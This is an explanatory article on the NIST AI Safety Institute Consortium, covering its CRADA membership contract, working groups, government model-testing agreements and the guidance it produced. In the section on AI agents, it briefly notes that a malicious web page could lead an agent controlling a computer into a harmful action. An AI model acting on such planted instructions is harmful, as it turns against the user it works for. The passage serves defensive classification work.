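# The research agreements between NIST and the members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

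## What the consortium was and what kind of contract its members signed

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) was a group of companies, universities, public bodies and nonprofits that worked on ways to test artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, convened the group. NIST launched it in February 2024 and has called it the NIST AI Consortium since May 29, 2026. To join, an organization signed a standard research contract with NIST, called the consortium agreement.

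Each member signed a contract to do research with NIST. The contract set no safety rules for the member's own products, so a company such as OpenAI could sign it and keep releasing models as before. NIST could not impose such rules by other means either. It publishes measurement methods, guidelines and voluntary standards but does not regulate AI companies.

### From an executive order to a consortium

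On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Three days later, NIST (2023) summarized the agency's tasks under the order in a call for collaborators. NIST was to write a companion, for generative AI, to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 that helps organizations manage the risks of their AI systems. It was also to produce guidance on authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI-made content, start work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and create environments for testing AI systems. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST that the government had announced on November 1 at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, would be central to this work. NIST described the consortium as a core element of the institute.

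NIST issued the formal invitation on November 2, 2023, in the Federal Register, the government's journal of official announcements. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), said that NIST wanted to use its partners' resources and capabilities to meet the requirements of the executive order. It listed nine lines of work, including guidelines that could feed into industry standards, benchmarks for capabilities that might cause harm, testing environments, tools for authenticating digital content, and guidance on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). NIST also promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

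Any organization could apply if it had expertise, products, data or models to contribute. Applicants sent a letter of interest describing the role they would play, the expertise they would bring, and the products, services or data they would use in the joint work. NIST would then choose among the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. The criteria did not cover how carefully an applicant built or used AI, so membership did not show that an organization handled AI responsibly, despite the word "safety" in the consortium's name.

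NIST had first asked for letters by December 2, 2023, but more than 600 had arrived by January 15, 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). (The page gives the opening date as November 2, 2024, which must be a misprint for 2023.) Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on February 8, 2024, with more than 200 members by NIST's count. NIST told the remaining applicants that they were still eligible and would hear from it either way.

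The consortium grew after the launch. When NIST renamed it in May 2026, the agency said it had brought together more than 280 organizations. It is less clear how many of them were still taking part by then. NIST wrote in its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* that it had sent contract amendments to all original members "with active CRADAs", so some members' agreements may have ended.

### Who joined

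NIST's inaugural list includes most of the large American AI developers of the time: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, but not Elon Musk's xAI. The chipmakers include NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and the banks include JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Cornell and Johns Hopkins are among the many universities. Several small organizations that specialize in testing AI models or studying their risks also joined, such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

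Many members were civil society groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance, UnidosUS and Queer in AI. Many others were trade bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum and the Information Technology Industry Council. A few were government agencies: California's Department of Technology, the Kansas Office of Information Technology Services, and the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. The tractor maker Deere & Company and the New York Public Library were also members.

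The same standard text had to suit every member, from a company that trains the most capable models to a library that doesn't train any. For example, a duty to hand over new models for inspection would have been meaningless for most signatories. Anything specific to a member had to go in the part of the agreement where that member listed its own contributions.

Five names on the list are labeled "Provisional Member": the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the largest US federation of trade unions, the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. NIST did not explain the label there. The only clue comes from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which is not on the inaugural list. In Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, a research group at the university stated that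 Illinois had joined as a provisional member on the day of the launch. The group announced its participation only afterwards. The label may therefore mean that NIST had accepted an organization that had not yet completed its paperwork, but this is a guess, so the union body's status at the launch remains uncertain.

The 2026 rules allow only legal entities to join, so individuals cannot become members in their own right. NIST accepts organizations from outside the United States after the same screening it applies to all applicants.

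### What a CRADA is

The consortium agreement was a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created this type of contract in 1986 so that federal laboratories could work with outside partners and transfer technology to them. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the government, through its laboratory, may provide staff, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property or other resources, with or without reimbursement. The outside party may provide the same resources, as well as money. Both sides' contributions must go toward "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission.

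Under a CRADA, the laboratory may take money from its partner but may not pay the partner. Congress gave no reason in the text, but the rest of the definition suggests one. It excludes procurement contracts, which agencies use to buy goods or services, and "cooperative agreements" in the technical sense of title 31, which fund someone else's work. If NIST paid a member for research, it would be buying or subsidizing that research, and federal law has separate kinds of agreement for both. AISIC members therefore received no federal money under the agreement, so NIST could not withhold payment from a member that contributed little.

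A CRADA is useful to NIST because the agency cannot order a developer to lend it engineers, data or a model. The agreement gives NIST legal authority to accept them when a developer offers, and to contribute its own staff and equipment to the same project without running a purchasing competition.

The law also bars a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a CRADA partner. The laboratory may protect results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have fallen into either category had they come from the partner. This protection can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the law through which the public requests government records. These provisions make it easier for a company to take part, but harder for an outsider to find out what the company did. Each agency must keep a record of its CRADAs,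 but section 3710a does not require it to publish that record.

Much of the section deals with patents. If a laboratory gives a partner exclusive rights to an invention that federal staff helped to make, the government can force the partner to license the invention to others in exceptional circumstances, such as when the partner breaks a promise to manufacture in the United States. Congress wrote no comparable remedy for cases where a partner contributes less to the research than it promised, so those cases depend on the terms of each agreement.

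Some participants may not have signed a CRADA. In its 2023 notice, NIST said that if the law barred an organization from signing one, NIST might admit it, at the agency's discretion, under a separate non-CRADA agreement. NIST kept this option in 2026. It did not say which kinds of organization it had in mind. Section 3710a expressly lists state governments and universities among the parties with which a laboratory may sign a CRADA, so they would not ordinarily need the exception, although other laws may restrict a particular body. The standard consortium agreement may not describe the obligations of any member admitted this way.

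### The White House commitments and the bilateral agreements

The consortium agreement is easy to confuse with two other arrangements from the same period, partly because the large developers took part in all three.

The consortium agreement was separate from the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says the companies agreed to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models, share details with the new Commerce Department body, and follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. These commitments concerned how a company handled its own models, which the consortium agreement did not cover. No research contract with NIST backed them, and a university or bank did not take them on by joining AISIC.

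On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump published a successor to the commitments, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping these commitments.

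The other arrangement is the bilateral agreement, a separate deal between the government's AI institute and a single developer. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came on August 29, 2024, and each took the form of a memorandum of understanding. NIST explained in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and risks with the company, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Both companies were on the consortium's inaugural list and had been members for more than six months, but NIST still presented the memoranda as the first agreements of their kind, which suggests that consortium membership did not already cover this work.

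By 2026 the bilateral agreements had become the main channel for government testing of new models. On May 5 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which had not been on the consortium's first list. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and said that developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which were with Anthropic and OpenAI according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary federal framework for testing models before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported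 that officials completed the framework by the August deadline and that it covers assessments of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The administration has not published it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to the text, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it "voluntary" in name only. The nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). By November the institute, renamed again as CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research,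 according to ABC News.

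## What the agreement required of members

NIST's reference copy of the consortium agreement is a template dated December 15, 2023, about eight weeks before the launch. Each organization signed its own copy, including an Appendix A that sets out the joint work (the Research Plan) and lists the materials and equipment the member will bring. A member could promise more in its Appendix A than the template requires, so the template shows only the minimum that every member accepted.

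### Money, effort and contributions

Article 3.5 required each member to pay NIST $1,000 a year and make an "intellectual contribution". The template sets a single fee, so Apple owed the same as the New York Public Library. Payment is the easiest duty to check, because NIST can see from its accounts whether a member has paid. The intellectual contribution is harder to check, because the phrase could cover a year of an engineer's time or a page of comments on a draft.

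Article 3.2 requires members to carry out the Research Plan on a "reasonable efforts" basis. In ordinary contract terms, a member must make a sensible attempt at the work but does not breach the agreement just because the research fails or runs late. The same wording already appears in NIST's general template from 2014, *Cooperative Research & Development Agreement*, and in its *Dietary Supplement Laboratory Quality Assurance Program Consortium Cooperative Research and Development Agreement*, so it was not a special concession to AI companies.

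Under Article 3.6, NIST expects each member to join at least one working group. An expectation is weaker than a duty, so a member that joins no group has not clearly breached the agreement.

Article 3.3 covers the materials and equipment that a member brings, which the agreement calls Collaborator Contributions. The member lists these in Appendix A, and the AISIC template allows the list to be exact or vague, so how much the clause demands depends on what the member writes. CRADAs vary widely in how precise they are. *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (Allegra 2008) describes one between the US Air Force and a Florida company that wanted to improve a conveyor for assembling bombs. Its goals included measurable ones, such as raising the load limit of a metal frame from 4,000 to 6,000 pounds and the capacity of a hoist to three tons. An Army CRADA on energy bars was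 much looser and said that each side would provide "some or all" of the items on a list.

NIST did say what kinds of help it wanted. It asked for technical expertise in one or more of 17 areas, which are the same in the agreement as in NIST's Federal Register notice. They fall into four rough groups:

- building and running AI: system design and development, deployment, and data with its documentation
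- testing AI: metrology (the science of measurement), red-teaming, explainability and interpretability, and methods for test, evaluation, validation and verification
- the qualities and oversight of AI: safety, fairness, governance, and AI that is "trustworthy" or "responsible"
- people and society: how humans and AI work together, workforce skills, economic analysis, psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits), and socio-technical methods, which study a technology together with the people who use it

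The list helps explain the odd mix of members. A trade union could offer knowledge of workforce skills, and a civil rights group could work on fairness, without having trained a model.

NIST also invited applicants to contribute models, data, products, infrastructure for the consortium's projects, and space to host researchers, workshops and conferences. It warned them that it could not guarantee it would use the products they proposed.

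### The five working groups

At a workshop before the agreement was final, NIST proposed four working groups: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. The final agreement has five groups. None is devoted to society and technology, though the list of expertise includes several of that group's subjects. Red-teaming, which NIST had first placed under capability evaluation, has its own group.

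| Working group | Task |
|---|---|
| Risk Management for Generative AI | Help write a companion, for generative AI, to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| Synthetic Content | Find and develop ways to authenticate, label and detect AI-made content |
| Capability Evaluations | Write guidance and benchmarks for testing what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm, and help provide places to run such tests |
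| Red-Teaming | Write guidelines that developers can follow when they attack their own systems to find weaknesses |
| Safety & Security | Write guidelines for managing the risks of dual-use foundation models, very capable general-purpose models that people could also turn to harmful ends |

The same five groups appear in NIST slides from June 2024 (NIST, 2024), so the structure was still in place after the launch. Each of the five tasks ends in a document, a benchmark or a testing facility that developers may use, but the template does not require members to adopt any of these outputs.

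Article 4.6 keeps tests of specific models outside the consortium when those tests raise national security concerns. The Capability Evaluations group, whose subject included dangerous capabilities, could still write tests for them. For example, to find out whether AI systems could help someone produce a dangerous virus, its members could agree on what kinds of question to ask, how to score the answers and what a human expert's score would be for comparison. If NIST then wanted to run the test on a developer's unreleased model, it would need a separate agreement with that developer, such as NIST's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI.

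The split is sensible because the consortium had hundreds of members, some of them direct competitors, and intended to publish its results. Few developers would want to learn in front of the other members that their new model was good at designing weapons, and the government would not want that either. The boundary is less clear in practice, because researchers have to try a benchmark on some models to find out whether it works. A routine trial could produce a worrying result, and the work would then presumably have to move elsewhere. Under Article 4.6, membership alone also did not let universities and nonprofits see the most sensitive tests.

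### Secrets, results and inventions

Articles 4.1 and 4.2 limit the sharing of proprietary information, such as trade secrets. Companies have good reason to care about these limits. In the bomb conveyor case, the Air Force gave the company's proprietary information to people who had no right to it, and Allegra found that the Air Force had repeatedly broken the CRADA. A developer that joined AISIC could reasonably decide to share as little proprietary information as possible, regardless of the contract's confidentiality terms.

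Under Article 4.5, a member may not release results of the joint work until NIST publishes the Collective Results, the combined findings of all the members. This stops a member from announcing a flattering partial result early. Members get 30 days to review the Collective Results before publication, which lets a company check the draft for its own trade secrets.

The embargo is hard to reconcile with the "open and transparent" work that NIST promised in its notice. A university team that found a serious flaw in a common testing method during the joint research would have to wait for NIST before telling anyone outside. The public can read the work only after NIST publishes it. Because NIST combines the findings, readers may not be able to tell which members did the research.

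Article 5.1 puts the inventions and writings that come out of the joint work into the public domain, where anyone may use them without permission or payment. This is unusually generous to the public. Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory must normally offer its CRADA partner the option of an exclusive license, within an agreed field, to any invention that federal staff help to make. The partner may also keep the title to an invention that its own employees make alone, in exchange for giving the government a free license to use it. AISIC members gave up both rights. The article covers only the joint work, so it gives nobody rights to a model that a developer built on its own.

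### Who decides, and how a member leaves

Articles 3.6 and 3.7 give NIST final authority over the consortium's work. Members may argue for a different benchmark or a stricter guideline, but they cannot outvote the agency. This protects the work from being controlled by the large developers, but it also allows a change of government to redirect the whole project.

Article 6.1 requires any amendment to be identical for all members, and a member that does not sign it loses its agreement. Members therefore cannot negotiate private exemptions from a new term or stay on the old terms. In 2026, NIST told members that they did not need to reapply but had to sign an amendment.

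The agreement runs until January 15, 2029, but Article 6.2 lets either NIST or the member leave on 30 days' notice.

### The case for a light contract

There is a good argument that NIST asked members for the right amount rather than too little. A fee of $1,000 a year lets a small nonprofit join the same working group as Google. Members share the results with one another and eventually with everyone, including companies that never joined. No member can patent a testing method and charge its rivals to use it, which matters a great deal if the method is to become an industry standard.

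Heavier duties would also have been hard to write for such a varied group. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticized the 2023 White House commitments for giving the same promises to companies with very different businesses. Some companies that largely did not develop models had promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The consortium agreement avoids this problem by letting each member describe its own contribution. NIST also could not force developers to join, so demanding access to their models might have kept out some of the members it most needed.

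The weakness of the design is that a member can also join for the announcement and then do very little.

### Was joining a safety commitment?

NIST and its partners described the consortium in ways that could make membership sound like a stronger commitment than the agreement required. NIST's parent department announced the "First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said it was proud to be a founding member and accurately described the consortium's work as developing methods and standards for measuring and assuring safety. In Queen Mary University of London's announcement, the ethicist David Leslie called for "a commitment to ethical design, development and deployment" and said the consortium was a chance to build toward that commitment.

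Someone might argue from statements like these that the agreement is a binding contract whose purpose is safe and trustworthy AI, and that members therefore have a contractual duty to build safe AI.

Signing the AISIC agreement created obligations for both NIST and the member, as with an earlier CRADA between the Army and a small company that sold a commercial version of an energy bar from soldiers' rations. In *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (Firestone, 2013), the court treated that CRADA as a contract with an implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, and found that the Army had broken that duty. The Army also sought about $60,000 in unpaid royalties from the company. It lost that claim because it had breached the agreement first, not because a CRADA partner can ignore what it owes.

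The claim about purpose is also fair. Article 2.1 states the agreement's purpose in those terms, and the nine lines of work in NIST's notice fit that purpose.

Article 3 requires AISIC members to pay, to contribute and to make reasonable efforts on the Research Plan. None of these duties covers the products that a member sells, and the agreement's purpose does not add to them. Similarly, if several furniture makers agreed to develop a better fire test for sofas, the purpose would be safer sofas, but each company would only have to do its share of the research. It would not have promised that its own sofas would pass the test, or even that it would use the test.

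A court rejected a similar inference in *Jack J. Grynberg v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Randolph, 1995). The contract opened by saying that the seller wished to sell the gas under certain lands, but a later article obliged him to sell only the gas from wells connected to the buyer's pipeline. A federal agency relied on the opening words to conclude that he had committed all of the gas. The court disagreed, because an introductory clause may help to interpret a contract but cannot create rights beyond its operative terms. Article 2.1 is a numbered article, not a preamble, so a judge might give it more weight than the clause in *Grynberg*. But it would still have to attach to some duty, and the duties all concern the joint research.

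The energy bar case suggests that a court would be reluctant to find bad faith if a company signed an agreement for the sake of safe AI and then sold dangerous AI. In that case, the company objected that the Army had made similar agreements with other firms that wanted to sell energy bars. Firestone did not count this as bad faith, although it plainly hurt the company's prospects. Good faith required the Army to cooperate in the project it had agreed to, but did not give the company a general claim on how the Army behaved outside that project.

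In the White House commitments, companies made promises about their own models, including to have people inside and outside the firm red-team them, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. The White House set up no system to monitor these promises, so Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 points, using what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Both were AISIC members on the same standard terms. Apple had made the commitments only in July 2024, and a company with a low score may have done more than it published. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that membership did not hold companies to a common standard of safety.

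Under the agreement, members owed NIST only a reasonable effort on research that might help them or others make AI safer.

### Four cases

A developer that contributes staff but no model complies with the agreement, because its engineers supply expertise and the template does not require members to provide a model. NIST would have a much stronger complaint if the developer had listed access to a model in its own Appendix A and then withheld it, though the developer might reply that it had made reasonable efforts or that NIST had never asked to use the model. An outsider would need to see that company's Appendix A to know which situation applied.

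A member that pays its fee but attends no working groups has probably not breached the agreement by that alone, because Article 3.6 states only an expectation. The member could still send written comments or data. If it sends nothing at all, it has made no intellectual contribution and no visible effort, so it has very likely broken Articles 3.5 and 3.2. NIST would gain little by suing. The energy bar company sought about $1.95 million and proved that the Army had acted in bad faith, yet it recovered no damages, because the government showed that the losses would have happened anyway. NIST would find it even harder to quantify the harm from a member's absence. Its practical remedy is to end the agreement with 30 days' notice, though it could just as easily do nothing and keep the member on the list.

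The template agreement does not oblige members to follow the guidelines, even those they helped to write, so releasing an unsafe model does not in itself break the agreement. A member could break it by publishing joint results along with the model before NIST had released them, or by revealing another member's secrets. NIST could also end the agreement under Article 6.2 if it no longer wanted to work with the company, but this would not take the model off the market.

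A member may leave on 30 days' notice, whether it has lost interest or objects to a new amendment. It cannot take back inventions and writings that are already in the public domain. NIST must continue to protect the trade secrets it received, because the statute sets no end date for that duty. The joint research loses the member's future contributions. Leaving does not change the rules that apply to the member's own products.

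## What members said they would contribute and what the consortium produced

A company's "pledge" to AISIC may refer to the duties in the standard agreement, the contributions the company listed in its own Appendix A, or what it publicly said it hoped to do.

If a chipmaker promised in a press release to lend NIST 50 processors for a year and never delivered them, NIST would probably have no claim under the agreement unless the promise was also in the company's Appendix A. A journalist could still ask what had happened. Outsiders can read the template and the press releases, but not the members' completed appendices, which are likely to contain the most specific promises.

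### The unpublished lists

No member appears to have published its completed Appendix A or its letter of interest, and NIST does not appear to have released any under the Freedom of Information Act. In April 2024 the journalist Todd Feathers used the act to request the agendas and minutes of all the consortium's meetings, including those of its steering committee and working groups. NIST sent documents in reply, according to the record of the request on the website MuckRock, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers 2024). Minutes could show who attended a meeting and what they discussed, but Feathers did not ask for the members' contracts.

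In March 2025, ADF, a conservative Christian legal group, asked for communications containing certain words, such as "misinformation", between the US AI Safety Institute and consortium members (ADF 2025). These might show some of the work individual members did, but only on the subjects ADF chose.

Letters of interest may be easier to obtain than Appendix A. In its 2026 invitation, NIST told applicants to leave out proprietary information and said it would not treat anything they sent as proprietary. A company that applied on those terms could hardly object that its letter contained trade secrets. But a letter shows only what an organization offered before NIST accepted the organization, which may then have agreed to something different or delivered nothing.

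### What members announced

At the launch, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, thanked members for "all of the resources and expertise they will be contributing", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*. The members' own announcements contain little information about what those resources were.

NVIDIA gave one of the more detailed accounts of what it would contribute. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, the company said it would take part in working groups and planned to draw on its computing resources, its practices for risk management and model transparency, and several of its open-source tools for safety, red-teaming and security. It did not say how much computing it would provide, or when. One of the tools, NeMo Guardrails, helps developers keep a language model's answers accurate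 and on topic. NVIDIA already offered it to everyone, so confirming that it exists does not show that the company gave the consortium anything new.

In the same announcement, NVIDIA mentioned a $30 million contribution to a National Science Foundation pilot program that aims to give more researchers access to AI tools. That promise has an amount and a recipient, so it is possible to check later whether NVIDIA kept it. The company gave no comparable figure for AISIC.

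In the announcement that Newswise carried, Lav Varshney, who leads the University of Illinois research group involved, said the group was thrilled to contribute to public policy and to help build AI in a socially responsible way, but did not name a dataset, tool or project. Two years later, in slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed Illinois among the organizations that had research or data agreements with CAISI, alongside METR, RAND, Carnegie Mellon and others. NIST said these partnerships gave it access to private benchmarks and proprietary data, among other things, but did not say which partner supplied what.

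NIST listed these organizations separately from the 290 or more that had signed the consortium agreement, although Illinois, METR and Carnegie Mellon had also joined the consortium. If Illinois lent NIST a benchmark, an outsider could not tell whether the university did so as a consortium member or under a separate agreement.

Other universities and nonprofits wrote mostly about their missions and records. USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC Viterbi Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium* cites the University of Southern California's rank as third in the nation for federal funding in computing and information sciences, and its billion-dollar computing initiative. Readers can check both claims, but neither is a promise to NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024) quotes the group's chief executive,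 Dan Correa, who said it was proud to "help shape frameworks" so that AI safety would keep pace with rapid advances. His statement does not specify what kind of work the group would do or how much.

In their launch statements, the large companies Meta and Cisco also expressed support for the consortium without saying what they would contribute. *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024), published on the technology site TechRepublic, includes both statements.

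*BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024) reports that Blili-Hamelin, an employee of the small AI auditing firm BABL AI, took part in the consortium's plenary meeting that December. This is better evidence than a statement of support, because it gives a person, an event and a date. But attending a meeting is a small contribution, and Blili-Hamelin may have done much more that BABL AI was not free to describe.

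The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the union body among the provisional members, does not seem to have announced anything. Its name is also missing from a later NIST list headed "NIST AI Consortium Members", but so are many others. Only seven of the 22 organizations under the letter A on the inaugural list (NIST, 2024) appear on the later one, and BABL AI is missing too. Some of these organizations may have left, and others may not yet have signed the 2026 amendment, so a missing name is weak evidence about whether an organization completed its membership or what it did.

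Vague announcements do not prove bad faith, because in February 2024 the working groups had barely started and many members could not have known what NIST would need from them. The agreement later stopped members from releasing joint results before NIST published the combined findings, so a member that worked hard for two years could have left much the same public record as one that did nothing.

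### What the working groups produced

Another way to trace the members' work is to start from the documents that the five working groups were supposed to help write. NIST published three guides on the groups' subjects:

- NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile, describes 12 risks of generative AI, such as false answers and help with making weapons, and suggests actions for managing them.
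- NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) reviews ways to mark, trace and detect AI-made material.
- The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers on how to stop people from using powerful models to cause serious harm.

| Working group | Closest document | Status | Outside contributors whom NIST credited |
|---|---|---|---|
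| Risk Management for Generative AI | Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Final, July 2024 | "The community", including a separate public working group |
| Synthetic Content | Report on synthetic content (NIST AI 100-4) | Final, November 2024 | "The community" |
| Safety & Security | Guidance on misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1) | Second public draft, January 2025 | More than 70 experts who sent comments |
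| Capability Evaluations | No separate guide known; appendices to NIST AI 800-1 cover the subject | Draft | As above |
| Red-Teaming | No separate guide known; NIST AI 800-1 covers part of the subject | Draft | As above |

NIST did not credit the consortium for any of the three. The Generative AI Profile mentions the consortium only in a standard paragraph about NIST's AI work. Its acknowledgements name eight NIST staff members and guest researchers, and the Generative AI Public Working Group.

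That public group was separate from the consortium. NIST ran it as an open online process limited to four subjects: governance, the origins of content, testing before release, and incident disclosure. NIST wrote that the profile's suggested actions mainly address those subjects, so the public group visibly influenced the final text. Consortium members may also have influenced it, but NIST did not record any such influence.

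For the synthetic content report, NIST thanked "the community" and ten named staff members and guest researchers, and said that the report reflected public feedback, including answers to a formal request for information. "The community" may include consortium members as well as anyone else who wrote in.

The misuse guidance has the clearest record of outside influence. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute published a first draft in July 2024 and revised it after comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The revisions included three new appendices, on methods for measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyberattacks. The institute took comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025, but does not seem to have published a final version. NIST's March 2026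 slides list three newer documents on evaluation and monitoring, NIST AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, but not the misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1.

The consortium may have influenced the appendix on chemical and biological misuse. Members presented research on testing models for this kind of misuse in December 2024, about six weeks before the second draft came out. NIST has also said that the original consortium had a Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which it is now restarting. The institute is unlikely to have ignored that group while writing on the same subject. Still, the timing only makes a connection plausible, and NIST publicly credited the people who commented on the draft.

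There is less evidence of a contribution on red-teaming. President Biden's executive order had called for guidelines on red-teaming, and the institute cited that instruction as part of the basis for its misuse guidance. The Red-Teaming group could therefore have contributed to that document instead of writing its own. By 2026 CAISI had built a system that automatically searches for effective attacks on AI models, but NIST presented this as CAISI's work.

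Acknowledgements are an imperfect test of what the consortium contributed. Someone from a consortium member could also have attended the public working group and commented on a draft, and NIST might have credited only one of these roles. A consortium member that commented on a draft could also have done so without joining the consortium. The acknowledgements don't establish whether the consortium improved the three guides, but they do show that NIST had other sources of outside advice for each.

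### The workshop on AI agents

NIST clearly credited the consortium for one publication, *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which it published in August 2025. It presents the results of an AISIC workshop that NIST and CAISI's predecessor held that January with about 140 experts on AI agents, systems that use tools such as web browsers and code editors to act for a user.

The workshop addressed how to describe what AI agents can do. A company that adds another company's agent to its product needs to know, for example, whether the agent can only read files or can also delete them. NIST wrote that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive classification of agents' tools that would make this easier to explain.

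Participants suggested seven ways to classify tools, including by what a tool does, how much harm it could cause, how reliably a model can use it and how easily people can monitor it. They did not settle on one. NIST then published two classifications based on the discussion. One sorts tools by whether they help an agent perceive its surroundings (such as an internet search), help it reason (such as a calculator) or let it act (such as a robotic arm).

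The other classification sorts agents by whether they can change things or only read them, and by whether they work in a trusted environment. An agent that reads the open internet to write a research report is in an untrusted environment but can't change anything there. An agent that controls a whole computer and goes online can change things while in an untrusted environment, so a malicious web page could lead it to take a harmful action.

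NIST wrote that the consortium "contributed valuable expertise" to these classifications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites them under the joint names of CAISI and the consortium. The work is a useful but modest web page that NIST invited readers to expand on. NIST did not name the 140 experts or their employers, so even here outsiders cannot tell which member contributed which idea.

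In its March 2026 slides, NIST mentioned a workshop on classifying agents' tools, apparently the one described above, among CAISI's work on agent security, but did not mention the consortium there. So members may also have helped with other projects that NIST described only as its own.

### The December 2024 plenary

Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* gives the date as December 7, but Werner gives December 3, which is more likely because December 7 was a Saturday. BABL AI described the meeting as members-only, with an option to join remotely.

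NIST reported that the consortium had more than 290 member companies and organizations, as well as state and local governments, and had been "hard at work" in all five areas. One of the three presentations NIST described was about a voluntary template that organizations could use to report how they manage the risks listed in the Generative AI Profile. This work came after NIST had finished the profile, so it is better evidence of the consortium's activity than the profile itself.

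Another presentation covered the chemical and biological research. Members had looked at how to assess a model's capabilities, describe the threats it might add to, and design the tests. The last presentation covered safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service, including the remaining difficulties and the next steps.

NIST did not say which members had done this work, and did not publish the findings with its report. The presentations show that people were working on specific problems, but not how much progress they had made. For example, "identifying paths" toward better tests for biological risk could mean a detailed research program or a list of open questions.

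NIST promised research priorities for 2025 in its headline but did not list them in the report. The only firm plan was to open a new application process for members in 2025. NIST was still not accepting new letters of interest, according to an FAQ page it last updated in June 2025.

### Was the work "open and transparent"?

When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it was unclear what the group had been doing and that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

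Taken literally, this claim is too strong. NIST published its goals in the 2023 notice, and NIST slides from June 2024 list the five working groups. The plenary report is a public record of a meeting, and the work on AI agents is a small accomplishment. Feathers also obtained documents from NIST through a legal request, although the public should not need one to follow work that an agency has promised to do in the open.

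FedScoop was right about the larger problem. More than two years after the launch, a reader could find almost nothing from NIST about what a particular member had done. The agency does not seem to have published a list of who joined which working group, regular progress reports, or anything it labeled the consortium's Collective Results.

NIST published its misuse guidance as a draft, explained what it had changed and invited anyone to comment again, so it could argue that it was open where it mattered most. It also had good reasons to keep some of the consortium's work private. Members needed to protect trade secrets, and a detailed account of how to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help people who would misuse it. But these reasons don't explain why NIST could not say that a given university had joined the Synthetic Content group, or thank the consortium in a report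 that its members helped to write.

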